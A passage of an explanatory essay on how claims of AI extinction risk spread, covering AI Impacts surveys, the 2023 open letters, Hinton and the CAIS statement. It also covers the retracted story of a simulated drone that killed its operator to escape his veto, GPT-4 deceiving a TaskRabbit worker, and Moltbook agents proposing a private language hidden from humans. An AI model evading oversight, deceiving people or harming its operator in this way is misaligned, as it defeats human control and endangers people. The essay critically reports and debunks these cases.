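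The largest change came in BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. It omitted Harris's 10%, though the article quoted it. Taken literally, the headline is too weak, because anyone who gives an outcome a probability above zero believes it could happen, and three-quarters of respondents gave "extremely bad" more than zero. But many readers will have taken it to mean that half of researchers expect extinction, which is much too strong.

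Accuracy did not decline with every retelling. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives the correct 48% and quotes "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Its mistakes are small. It describes the respondents as 738 conference attendees, but they were people who had published conference papers, and only 559 of them answered that question. The retellings differ from the medical citations Greenberg traced, where the wording tended to grow more certain. Here, writers who went back to the report were more accurate than those who relied on memory or on each other.

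### A larger survey with the same questions

A new survey could show whether the 162 people had been an unusual group, which repeating the figure could not. In October 2023, AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to 20,066 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 replies, or 15% of those with working email addresses. Grace and colleagues repeated the three questions about catastrophe and added a fourth, a version of the general question limited to the next 100 years. Each respondent got the question about five outcomes and one of the other three, chosen at random.

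| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Number answering | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

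The result that Harris had quoted held up. Four times as many people answered, and half of them again put the chance of loss of control at 10% or more. Estimates were again higher for loss of control than for the general question, although loss of control should be the less probable of the two. This time the gap in the last column was only four points, 51% against 47%, small enough that chance could explain it. The medians, 10% and 5%, make the difference look much larger.

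Answers to the question about five outcomes became less pessimistic between 2022 and 2023. The share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters and a great deal of news about extinction came between the two surveys. If hearing the claim so often made researchers more worried, the effect was too small to show up here. However, the fall may reflect a difference in who finished the survey rather than a change of mind. Only 73% of respondents finished it in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, so the 2022 results may have missed more of the people who lost patience with it.

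When the team released the results in January 2024, many news outlets reported the median. Semafor's headline, *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, presented a wide range of answers as a single shared estimate. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a non-zero chance, when 48% of them had given at least a 5% chance. IFLScience called the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment a mean. The mean was 9% on the related question about "extremely bad" outcomes, so readers may have underestimated the average answer.

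One error began with the researchers, who write in one passage of the paper that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. IFLScience repeated the phrase. The abstract has the correct wording, "at least". The median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%, so no more than half of the people asked could have answered above 10%.

The survey also included findings that could have supported calmer stories. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 55% attributed other people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. A typical respondent seems to have thought that much of the worry was confused but that the danger still deserved more research, a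 view that is hard to convey in a headline.

### Who replied and who did not

About five in six of the researchers contacted did not take part, and critics suspect that they were less worried than those who did. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. Suppose researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Then the 38% in the 2023 survey would correspond to about 23% of all the researchers contacted, and the 51% to about 34%. The popular claim of "half" would be wrong, although a quarter to a third of the field would still be a lot of people.

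Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants $50 so that people without strong views would also have a reason to reply. Grace's best evidence is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey because it worries them, so the median is hard to blame on campaigners. This evidence is less useful for the claim about half of researchers, which depends on how many people gave 10% or more.

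The team also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. The comparison covered characteristics such as sex, region and number of citations, but the non-respondents' views on extinction are unknown.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) that he read the survey's questions and declined to take part because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 in total, left without answering anything. Grace replies that these people could see only the first three pages, and that extinction does not come up until the third.

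Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that other busy senior people did too. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to take part, at 69% of the average rate for people contacted. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who took part gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents, so a shortage of senior people probably did not change the result much. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might have answered differently, so the survey represents people who publish at technical conferences better than it represents everyone who studies AI.

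Most respondents to the 2022 survey never saw the question about loss of control, because AI Impacts assigned it at random. The common complaint that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted answered it, fewer than 4%, therefore exaggerates how many declined to answer. Random assignment makes a result less precise, but it doesn't favour either side. The 17% response rate and the 27% of respondents who did not finish are better grounds for caution. Grace's answer about dropouts uses the completion rate from 2023, which was much higher than in 2022.

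### Whether the numbers mean anything

Dietterich also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that, with that assumption, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes the 48% without mentioning the condition, but it does not apply to the extinction questions, which did not include that assumption and produced higher shares in 2023.

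Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, complaining that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace concedes part of this, writing that it is unclear what kind of disaster respondents have in mind and that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. She accepts that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

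Researchers may not have a definite probability in mind at all. Dietterich does not think most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer, and the survey's results partly support him. The team asked separately when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but respondents gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. If a change of wording can move a forecast by almost 70 years, the exact percentages for extinction deserve little trust either.

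Estimates of small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger's team in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those asked in the ordinary way. Grace answers that only one study has found this effect, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. The second point is plausible for people who use probabilities at work, but nobody has tried the lightning example on them, though the experiment would cost little.

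Grace does not claim that the forecasts are reliable. Her main defense of the survey is that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers show otherwise. She also points out that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, whether or not anyone writes them down. Both points are sound, but they support a claim about opinion within the field and give no reason to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of the danger.

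### What other surveys found

The AI Impacts surveys share a team, a method and most of their questions, so a fault in the method would affect all of them. Surveys by other teams are a better check for such a fault, and several have produced lower numbers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. Among the 373 who answered a similar question about long-run impact, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. This survey defined high-level machine intelligence differently, so its results are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts.

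Karger's team also asked several groups in 2022 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. These groups were small. The question also covered only extinction, and only until 2100, and both limits should produce lower numbers than an open-ended question that includes disempowerment. The results are still a reason not to treat the AI Impacts figures as estimates of extinction.

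More recent surveys have not settled the question. O'Donovan and colleagues published one in 2025 that had 53% more respondents than the 2023 survey but a response rate of only 4%. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They attended because they were concerned about the subject, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its 2025 FAQ still described the results as "coming soon". The newest answers it had published by then were from October 2023, and researchers may have become more or less worried since.

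### How far the popular version is wrong

The popular version gets the number roughly right but misdescribes the outcome and the respondents. Between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question, so "half" is the top of the range. Shortening "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction" is a more serious mistake, because AI Impacts never asked about extinction separately. Generalizing from "researchers who replied" to "AI researchers" is also more serious, because little is known about those who didn't reply.

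An accurate version of the claim would say that in two surveys, roughly half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. That result is still striking, and it is evidence against dismissing the worry as a fringe view. It cannot support claims about much shorter periods, such as the estimate of over 10% within a decade that Axios reported from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger in September 2026, because the shortest period in any of the extinction questions was 100 years.

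## The open letters and public warnings of 2023

Less than a week after Harari, Harris and Raskin published their essay in the New York Times, all three appeared among the signatories of an open letter asking AI companies to stop their largest projects. An essay in TIME, a famous scientist's departure from Google, a one-sentence statement and several official speeches followed between then and November. Reporters often presented each warning with the earlier ones, so the case for concern seemed to grow every few weeks, though much of the growth was in the number of people making it.

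### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but most people first heard of it on 28 or 29 March. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also called for new regulators, outside audits and ways to mark AI-generated content.

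The Future of Life Institute's letter opens with its main factual claim, that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could bring "profound risks to society and humanity". One footnote supports this with twelve books and papers, and another cites two news articles in which Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, acknowledged dangers. Some of the twelve works argue at length that advanced AI could escape human control, but the letter does not set out their arguments. One of the books is by Max Tegmark, the institute's president. A reader could easily count the judgement of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, three times, because he wrote another of the books, signed the letter and, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), advised the staff who wrote it.

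The institute's list of prominent signatories begins with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, followed by Russell and Bart Selman, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Elon Musk is fourth, but journalists put him first. TIME's headline was *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), and Fortune's report began with Musk and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple (Kahn, 2023). Coverage of the letter's critics also led with Musk, as in The Star's *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023). Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The three researchers listed above Musk were better placed to judge the letter's main claim, but few newspaper readers would have recognised their names.

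Some of the signatures were forged. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that the names of Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the press embargo ended, so Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop work. The institute's Anthony Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had tightened its checks, but Altman's name appeared again after publication, soon followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that pranksters also signed as China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute explained that someone had shared the letter on social media too early. It stopped displaying new names until it could verify them, and said it had confirmed the ones at the top.

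The forgeries did little to weaken the evidence from the leading names, because reporters could check them. The total, which rose from about 1,100 on 29 March to 27,565 by 5 May and eventually to 31,810, is weaker evidence. People who signed in May could already see Bengio, Musk and thousands of others on the list, much like the later endorsers in an information cascade, so their signatures don't show much about what they would have concluded alone.

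Not all genuine signatories fully agreed with the letter. Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI, signed it and then tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, told Reuters that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". The institute answered that it had never expected full agreement. That is reasonable for a campaign, but it leaves readers unsure which of the letter's many claims each signatory meant to endorse.

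### Researchers who objected to being cited

The first work cited in the letter's main footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Three days after the letter became public, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, including marking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds, and of ignoring exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They were also dismayed by the letter's favourable media coverage.

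The same day, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the objections of four researchers. Three had co-written the Stochastic Parrots paper, including Margaret Mitchell, who later ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. The four had contributed to only two of the twelve works the letter cited, though the headline suggests a wider revolt. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and co-author of another cited work, stood by the letter.

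Tegmark replied that citing people meant only that they supported the footnoted sentence, not the whole letter. The first citation looks wrong even by that standard. The sentence is about AI with human-competitive intelligence, but Emily Bender, a co-author of the cited paper, wrote that the risks it described had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". Greenberg found the same kind of miscitation in medical papers. The mistake weakens the phrase "extensive research", but it doesn't affect the arguments in the eleven other works cited.

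The institute also answered the charge of hype. It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at most tasks, pointed to its work on present harms, and cited two concrete findings. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model built to design medicines could design chemical weapons instead. The system card for GPT-4, the report on tests and known risks that OpenAI published with it, described how the model could trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Both findings are more specific than anything in the letter, but they are evidence of misuse and deception, and arguing from them to human extinction would take several further steps.

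### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought the institute was asking for too little. He had been trying for about twenty years to persuade the AI industry that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and he explained his refusal in an essay that TIME published on 29 March. The institute had written that AI "can pose" profound risks, but Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

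Unlike the letter, the essay contains an argument that readers can examine. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that a powerful system that did not care would use the matter in their bodies for something else. He argued that it would not stay inside computers, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences sent by email. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he expected the first serious failure with such a system to leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thought that solving the problem could easily take thirty years and that no company had a workable plan.

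Critics can challenge any step of Yudkowsky's argument, for instance by arguing that weaker systems would fail first in ways people could survive and study. He cited no experiments and relied mainly on analogies, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a leading computer program. He also reported that many researchers expected catastrophe and were more willing to say so in private, but readers could not check this.

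The public argument soon turned to Yudkowsky's policy proposals. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. Critics accused him of calling for violence, and some claimed he had proposed nuclear strikes. In long replies added on 30 and 31 March, he said he meant that countries should accept the risk of another state's nuclear retaliation, not that they should use nuclear weapons first. The essay also came up at a White House press briefing. A dispute about airstrikes is obviously newsworthy, and people can take sides in it without any view on whether engineers could make a superhuman AI care about humans.

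Little in Yudkowsky's argument was new to specialists. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces these ideas to LessWrong, a web forum he founded in 2009, and rightly notes that coming from a small online community does not make them wrong. But the reasoning was probably new to most TIME readers, so his essay gave them more to evaluate than more signatures on an open letter would have.

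### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and one other researcher. On 1 May the New York Times published *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), an interview in which Hinton announced that he had left Google. Metz reported that Hinton worried first about misinformation, then about jobs and, in the longer term, about humanity. The BBC, Fortune and the German broadcaster DW also used the nickname "godfather" in their headlines.

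Small qualifications disappeared as the story spread. Hinton told the Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. The headline of Prakash (2023), *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reports the regret without that qualification. BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* includes a more ordinary reason for leaving, that he was 75 and it was "time to retire". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported Hinton's statement on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

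The news agency AFP made a worse error. Metz had quoted the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" from the pause letter, and noted that Hinton had not signed it. AFP reported that Hinton himself had told the Times that advances in AI posed these "profound risks". The South China Morning Post's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world* put the misattributed quotation in a summary above the article, and The Daily Star's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google* printed it too. Hinton might well have agreed with the words, but a reader who remembered them from March would have thought that a second, more eminent source had independently reached the same conclusion.

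Geoffrey Hinton had publicly discussed the possibility of human extinction before May 2023. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that when CBS asked him in March whether AI could wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He also told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less. His resignation from Google gave editors a news event and a reason to publish views he had already begun to express.

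Hinton's warning still deserved more weight than most signatures, because he had changed his mind rather than repeated an old warning, and he could explain why. He had long considered neural networks inferior to the brain at handling language. After seeing the larger systems that Google and OpenAI built in 2022, he decided that they might be better than the brain in some respects. He did not claim to have seen anything alarming inside Google, and the progress that impressed him was largely visible to other researchers, so he contributed an expert's fresh judgement of that evidence. His view of how fast AI would advance also left open whether an AI more intelligent than people would harm them.

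### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed, according to Goudarzi (2023), who introduced the statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as "yet another warning". The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact and so avoided the institute's problems with signatures.

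The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI. No leader from Meta had signed. Many of the signatories had not signed the March letter. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, signed both documents, so the two groups of experts overlapped.

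Such a short text suits the news far better than a technical argument. A reporter can print all of it, attribute it to famous people and meet the deadline, and the mention of nuclear war helps with the headline. Explaining why an AI might resist human control takes several paragraphs, and an editor may reasonably doubt that readers will finish them.

Brevity also made the statement easier to sign, because it contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it in good conscience, and so could Yudkowsky. The signatories did agree, but on much less than a reader might suppose.

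The center's own headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than its statement. The signatories had agreed that both dangers deserve priority, not that they are equally large. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) was closer to the text, but it attributed the warning only to executives, although scientists and others had also signed it.

The press release's evidence consisted of comparisons with the early atomic age and with pandemics before COVID-19, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. The poll measured public opinion, which two months of prominent warnings may have influenced. The center also wrote that the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, though signatures can establish only that many experts think it is.

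The center's stated aim was more modest. AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* quotes the preamble, in which the center wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Kuran and Sunstein described the same kind of silence. The signatures were good evidence that respected experts were worried. The heads of three leading laboratories and two of the most cited computer scientists had expressed their concern publicly, which was important news for anyone who believed that only outsiders worried about extinction.

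The signatures were much weaker evidence of how common the concern was. Nobody outside the center knew how many people it had asked or how many had declined, whereas AI Impacts had at least published a response rate. The signatures also couldn't strengthen the case that AI might cause extinction, because the signatories gave no reasons, and readers had to look elsewhere for any good ones Hinton and Bengio had.

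Opponents of the warnings also organised open letters. In July the BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, organised one rejecting the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", as Fortune (2023) reported. Its signatures usefully showed that some professionals disagreed, but like those on the earlier letters, they did not settle whether the warnings were right.

### The statement in official speeches

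On 13 September, in her annual address to the European Parliament, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted the center's whole sentence and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. She offered no new evidence about extinction, and the rest of the passage suggests that she did not regard it as an emergency. A few minutes later she announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to help them train their models.

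The sentence was by then more than three months old, and few editors would have run a new story about it. But a major speech by the president of the European Commission is news whatever it contains, so the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported the "risk of extinction" again in its account of her proposal. To readers, the claim now carried the Commission's authority, although she had taken it from the same 22-word sentence.

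Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also quoted the sentence in a speech on 26 October, but said people did not need to lose sleep over the danger yet. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction. Diplomatic agreement on that wording was politically significant and gave reporters another occasion to cover the subject, but the declaration included no evidence that would let a reader judge the risk.

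Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite von der Leyen's speech as an example of such warnings shaping policy, and argue that celebrated scientists give the warnings legitimacy and media attention. They also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. This is a reason not to assume that a warning rests on strong research because famous people signed it. The finding is not conclusive, because the review excluded books and unreviewed reports, where, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place.

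### What the signatories did next

No laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, within four months of signing. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but felt unable to stop alone. His claim about the leaders may be true, but it is another report of private opinion that outsiders cannot verify.

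In 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a new Future of Life Institute statement that went further than the 2023 pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton had not signed the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. Gadget Review's *AI Godfathers Lead Global Revolt to Pause Superintelligence Before Humanity Loses Control* reported that more than 800 public figures had signed the new statement at its launch, including Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. By 2026 it had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

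## The simulated drone and Moltbook: two stories and their corrections

Two days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, news outlets reported that a military AI had turned on the person supervising it. The open letters had asked readers to trust experts' judgement about future machines, but this story seemed to describe something that had already happened. The story's only source withdrew it by the next morning. In early 2026, the website Moltbook caused a similar scare, which was harder to correct because part of it was true.

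### Colonel Hamilton's drone

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation, held a conference on air combat in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. Robinson and Bridgewater, two of the society's editors, reported in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* that he had described a "simulated test" of a drone. Its task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," they quoted Hamilton as saying. The trainers then made it lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to give it orders.

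Hamilton described the test in the past tense and said "we were training it in simulation", so readers had no reason to suspect that it was imaginary. The editors put the passage under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. The passage took up a few paragraphs of a long article that also covered Swedish air bases and late payments to small suppliers.

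On 1 June Vice took the story to a general audience with a headline about a drone that "goes rogue" and kills its operator in a simulated test. The Guardian described "a virtual test staged by the US military". Details changed as other outlets retold it. In Fox News's headline the drone took out a "control tower". Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* said the drone found it more efficient to remove the operator than to wait for approval, but in Hamilton's account the problem was that the operator sometimes said no. Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* later pointed out that Hamilton was the only source for the claim that the simulation had taken place.

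The times below come from Vice's notes on its own updates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23–24 May 2023 | Hamilton speaks at the conference, and the society later publishes its write-up |
| 1 June | Vice, The Guardian and others report the test as real |
| 1 June, 8:37 pm | Vice puts quotation marks around "Kills" and stresses that nobody died |
| 2 June, 12:55 am | Vice changes its story and headline after the Air Force denies running the simulation |
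| 2 June, 7:30 am | Vice changes them again after the society reports that Hamilton "misspoke" |
| 2 June | An Instagram video tells the story as fact |
| 5 June | The fact-checking site PolitiFact publishes a correction |

The Air Force and Hamilton gave different explanations. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said that no such simulation had taken place and that the colonel's comments had apparently been taken "out of context". Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. If Hamilton misspoke, the society's editors had reported him fairly, and more context would not have corrected the error.

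The Air Force's denial was not conclusive by itself. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* noted that a press officer at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) acknowledged that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run or find out who had devised the thought experiment. Hamilton's retraction is much stronger evidence, because the claim had no other support.

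There were also reasons to doubt the story before the retraction. The War Zone had asked how a drone that needed human permission to strike could have attacked anyone without it, and why the programmers had deducted points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks. A reporter could have put these questions to Hamilton before publishing, though they did not prove that the test was fictional.

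### How far the correction travelled

Vice's original story drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. No published figure shows how many people saw the correction, so the share of the original audience it reached is unknown. Page views would not settle this, because Vice corrected the story on the same page and the total would combine readers of both versions.

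The correction was unusually fast and prominent. Vice rewrote its headline, and several other outlets ran new stories about the denial. But the War Zone left its original first paragraph above the update, so someone who read only the opening could still believe the test had happened. Tuquero (2023), in PolitiFact's *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, examined an Instagram video that appeared on the day of the retraction and told viewers that the drone "had a mind of its own".

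Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the damage was permanent. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023), he said that people who already distrusted military AI responded to the retraction by deciding that "it could have happened". This is one experienced person's impression, and he offered no data for it, but it describes how a correction can change little even when people believe it. They can accept that the test never took place and still keep the fear the story caused.

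### What readers saw on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only watch. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for its owner. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software that had become popular that month. Within five days, the site's claimed number of agents had reached 1.5 million.

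The posts that people shared elsewhere seemed to show machines forming their own intentions. Agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and discussed their own consciousness. In one exchange, an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and others proposed a private language only agents would understand. A headline in Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* said the network "threatens a 'total purge' of humanity", but added that some experts called it a hoax.

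Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Daily Dot reported that Elon Musk shared a post by Karpathy and wrote that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity", the predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Musk was commenting on Karpathy's remarks, so these were not two independent expert opinions. The screenshots Karpathy had quoted were fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

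### Who was behind the agents

Harlan Stewart traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Stewart was one of the first people to debunk the scare, though critics might have expected his employer to promote it. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, which has warned about human extinction for years.

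The security company Wiz had meanwhile found Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. One person could register millions with a simple program, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* reports that a Wired journalist found it fairly easy to pose as a bot with help from ChatGPT.

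The 17,000 figure shows that the advertised population was inflated, but not who wrote the posts. One person could own 88 agents that all write on their own, or own a single agent and dictate every word. Most registered agents also seem to have been silent. Platformer reported just over 124,000 posts when the site was claiming 1.5 million agents, so even if every post had come from a different agent, more than nine in ten would have posted nothing.

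Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts their owners prompted. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post will disturb the pattern. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

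Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest scored in between. Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had gone viral.

| Theme | What Li found about its origin |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | First account posted irregularly |
| Crustafarianism | First account posted irregularly |
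| Cryptocurrency promotion | First account posted irregularly |
| Manifestos against humanity | First account's timing was mixed, but such posts became about seven times rarer after a shutdown |
| "My human" | The phrase was in Moltbook's own instructions to agents |
| Secret languages | Unclear |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is useful evidence against the popular reading, but it is weaker than the precise percentages make it seem. An agent might post irregularly without any human involvement because it finds nothing to answer on some visits. Li treats a 44-hour shutdown in early February as the main check on the method, but explains its effect in two incompatible ways. Li writes in one passage that autonomous agents came back late because their owners had to log them in again, and in another that they came back early because they needed no such help. Li also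 takes the sophistication of the first post about consciousness as a sign of human writing, although language models routinely write fluently about consciousness.

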